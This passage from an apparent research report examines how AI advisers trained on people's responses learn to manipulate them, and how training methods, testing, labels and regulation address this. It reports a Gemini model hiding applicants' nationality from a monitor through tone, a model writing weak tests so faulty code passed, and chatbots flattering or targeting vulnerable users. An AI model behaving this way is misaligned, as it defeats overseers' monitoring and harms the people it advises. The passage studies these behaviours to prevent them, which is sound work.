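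| Training | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, first score only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many steps ahead, first score only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Many steps ahead, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

When the recommender was trained with a long horizon and only the first score, it changed users' tastes so much that its choices would not have appealed to them originally. Adding the other two scores largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this loss slight, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising. The higher scores in the last two columns don't prove that users were better off, because the recommender was trained directly to raise those scores.

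The method still worked when the recommender was trained on the network's estimates. That recommender's true total was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for one trained on the first score alone. The network estimated the second recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true value. The estimates still put the two in the right order, but a company that used them to check a recommender against a fixed safety limit might have approved the second, manipulative one.

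An adviser trained this way would also lose reward for causing changes that people welcome. If good advice leads someone to enjoy exercise, the second score would still rate each recommended workout by his old tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

### Shortening the horizon

*MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method that Farquhar and colleagues developed to keep the foresight of a long horizon without rewarding harmful plans that pay off later. The two kinds of training score a step differently:

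ordinary RL: score = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: score = reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The overseer, who can be a person or another AI model, must judge whether the step looks sensible without seeing what it led to. Suppose an adviser's flattery this week makes a client more likely to buy something next week. Ordinary RL gives the flattery credit for that sale, whereas MONA gives it no such credit unless the overseer approves of the flattery.

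The overseer therefore has to account for the long-term effects of advice. In the ten-round trust example, MONA would keep the adviser honest only if the overseer valued honest advice at least 1.8 points above self-serving advice, to offset the higher immediate reward for self-serving advice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks, none of which involved persuasion. In one, a Gemini model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor deducted points for any mention of nationality.

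With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing the nationality. With MONA, the model didn't learn this, and its decisions were about as good as the remaining information allowed. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model trained with ordinary RL still hid the nationality, so the monitor's penalty probably wasn't the reason.

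In another task, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then the program itself. Ordinary RL led it to write tests so simple that bad programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

MONA removes only the incentive for plans that need more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues state that it can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward immediately. The adviser also still gains by misleading the overseer, so MONA offers little protection when the overseer is the person receiving the advice. A different overseer might do better, but the model Williams and colleagues used to screen conversations missed the subtler forms of harm.

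Developers also can't simply combine MONA with ratings of later outcomes. In another test, the researchers based the overseer's approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The model again learned to pass on nationality through its tone. Ratings of later outcomes can expose a lie, but they also reward an adviser for influencing how the person will feel when they give the rating.

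The drawback is that a model trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. For example, experts at first mistook a famous winning move by the Go program AlphaGo for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems and suggest closer monitoring instead.

### Giving no credit for changing the person

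*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that keeps a long time horizon. Developers first decide which parts of the world are "delicate", meaning that their right state is hard to specify and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Training then scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate parts.

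One example is a machine trained to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the machine can push him into a river. Ordinary training teaches the machine to push him and take the short path. With the new method, the score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, whatever the machine does, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. It will still use the short path if he falls in by accident.

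This method is harder to apply to the gym's adviser. If its developers treated the visitor's feelings about his body as delicate, training would score the text on a prediction of how he would have responded without the added shame, and the shaming text would lose its advantage. The false deadline would keep its advantage, because it works by changing what he believes about the offer. If the developers treated his beliefs as delicate too, training would also stop rewarding the honest arithmetic, which works by changing what he believes about the price. Advice is supposed to change beliefs, so the method suits a system that recommends articles better than one that gives reasons.

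Farquhar and colleagues tested a training method that treats readers' preferences as delicate, meaning that the recommender has no incentive to change them. In a simulation where readers became more interested in whatever topics they saw, the method slowed the change in their preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Their preferences still changed, however, and even random recommendations shifted them somewhat. Because the method doesn't prevent unintended influence, it protects people only if that influence is harmless.

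It also requires an estimate of how the person would have changed if the system had acted differently. The researchers point out that experiments alone can't provide this estimate for effects that extend over several steps. Developers would have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions, and the system could learn to exploit errors in either.

### Testing the trained adviser

Changes to training can fail, so developers also need to test the resulting model. Akbulut and colleagues counted attempts at manipulation by having a language model search Gemini's messages for eight cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They checked this method against 5,401 human annotations of sample messages.

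In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate and the one told not to deceive differed greatly in how often they attempted manipulation, but hardly at all in how much they persuaded people. Developers need to measure both to assess risk, because an attempt that fails with one person may succeed with another, and a model can change minds without using any of the eight cues.

Companies can use simulated conversations to count a model's attempts at manipulation before release, but these are an imperfect substitute for real conversations. Gemini used more manipulative cues with simulated people than with real participants. Measuring whether the attempts succeed requires real participants, and a test in one country may be a poor guide to another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States.

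A fixed list of cues works best for methods that researchers already know. The false deadline at the gym would count as false urgency, but the list doesn't include flattery or quietly talking a user out of a booking, which one of the simulated chatbots learned to do. An adviser trained on people's responses can find other methods that aren't on the list. A fairer test would give the adviser its ordinary instructions and compare what it writes, and what people believe and do, before and after training.

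An average over all users can also hide harm to a few of them. In an invented example, a chatbot has one conversation with each of 10,000 users, of whom 2% are vulnerable. The table shows how many conversations contain harmful advice.

| Users | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 200 vulnerable users | 2 (1%) | 80 (40%) |
| 9,800 other users | 98 (1%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| All users | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |

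The overall rate of harmful conversations stays at 1%, although the risk to vulnerable users has risen fortyfold. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain about five harmful ones both before and after training, but 20 conversations with vulnerable users would usually contain none before training and about eight after it. A small sample of conversations with vulnerable users is therefore more informative than a much larger random sample.

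Testers may not know which users are vulnerable, and they can't ethically expose such people to harmful advice. They could instead write pairs of conversations that differ only in what the chatbot is told about the user, then compare the replies. But this works only if the testers guess which detail changes the replies. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, that detail was as minor as a liking for red.

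### Labels, warnings and resistance

Another approach is to prepare people for the advice, most simply by telling them that an AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read policy messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written, or unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate the messages seemed or whether people intended to share them. Leib and colleagues had found the same for advice about dice.

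Other experiments did find that people gave lower ratings to arguments or their source when told an AI wrote the text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, cites one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it.

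These results are compatible if labels affect people's opinion of the author more than they affect how far the message changes people's views. Someone may rate an AI's argument as weak and still move towards its conclusion. Measured changes of opinion are better evidence of whether labels protect people from persuasion than ratings of persuasiveness are, so the case for labels as a defence is poor. People may still have a right to know who wrote a message.

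A label could disclose what an AI adviser is rewarded for during training. Unlike "written by AI", a label such as "This assistant is trained to sell annual memberships" would give a gym visitor a reason to check the assistant's claims.

General warnings may not be enough either. The quiz takers whom Claude misled knew that their partner's input might not help, though they might have done worse without that warning. Knowing the outcome seems to help more. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed an always-wrong model much less often when they learned the correct answers. But people who get advice on pensions or diets rarely find out so quickly whether it was right.

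A course that teaches people to recognise manipulative methods might protect them from one version of an adviser but do little against the next if the adviser keeps learning from their responses. If half of the people it advises learn to ignore false deadlines, false deadlines earn less reward, and training shifts the adviser towards methods that still work on them. Researchers would have to test the course against an adviser that had retrained on the responses of people who had taken it.

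Safeguards that limit the AI adviser don't depend on people staying alert. When an AI was forced to write as slowly and briefly as human debaters, it was no longer more persuasive than they were, though the same limits would also shorten honest explanations.

### Whether the rules reach unintended manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, could apply even if a company trained an AI adviser to win approval and nobody intended it to manipulate people. This is because the Article prohibits certain manipulative techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour. But it also refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so people could dispute whether it covers a technique that emerged from training.

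As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the Article also applies only when a practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An adviser that talked a vulnerable person out of essential medication would probably meet that condition. One that led a million people to waste £5 each might not, although they would lose £5 million in total. An authority would have to show that the adviser caused the harm, and the company usually holds the records needed to do so.

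OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the safety provisions of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks of severe harm. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which people use a model for on purpose. But the definition also covers "the strategic distortion of human behavior" in general, so it doesn't clearly exclude manipulation that a model learned by itself.

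OpenAI sets out tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as still exploratory, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch an obvious problem such as GPT-4o's flattery, but only after the model has reached the public.

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles the most serious dangers, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

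Of these measures, only the Model Spec addresses a chatbot that learns by itself to manipulate users. The others concern customers who misuse the product. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. It also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Training an existing model on people's responses is a form of fine-tuning, so his criticism applies to it. Ten days after the date on the new framework, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

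By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company calls this level exploratory, and Google DeepMind (2026) presents the study by Akbulut and colleagues as related work.

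The threshold depends on what a model can do, so it could apply however the model acquired the ability. But Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, which it defines as harm by threat actors who use the model. If an AI adviser working for an ordinary business harms its own users, there is no threat actor. Several of the safeguards Google DeepMind lists, such as verifying users and moderating their accounts, would not prevent this harm, though safety training and monitoring might.

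The framework covers models that change after release. Google DeepMind compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed, so a series of small updates can together trigger another assessment. But the comparison relies partly on general tests of ability. The chatbot that learned to target 2% of its simulated users had hardly changed on general tests, so a similar adviser could avoid a closer look.
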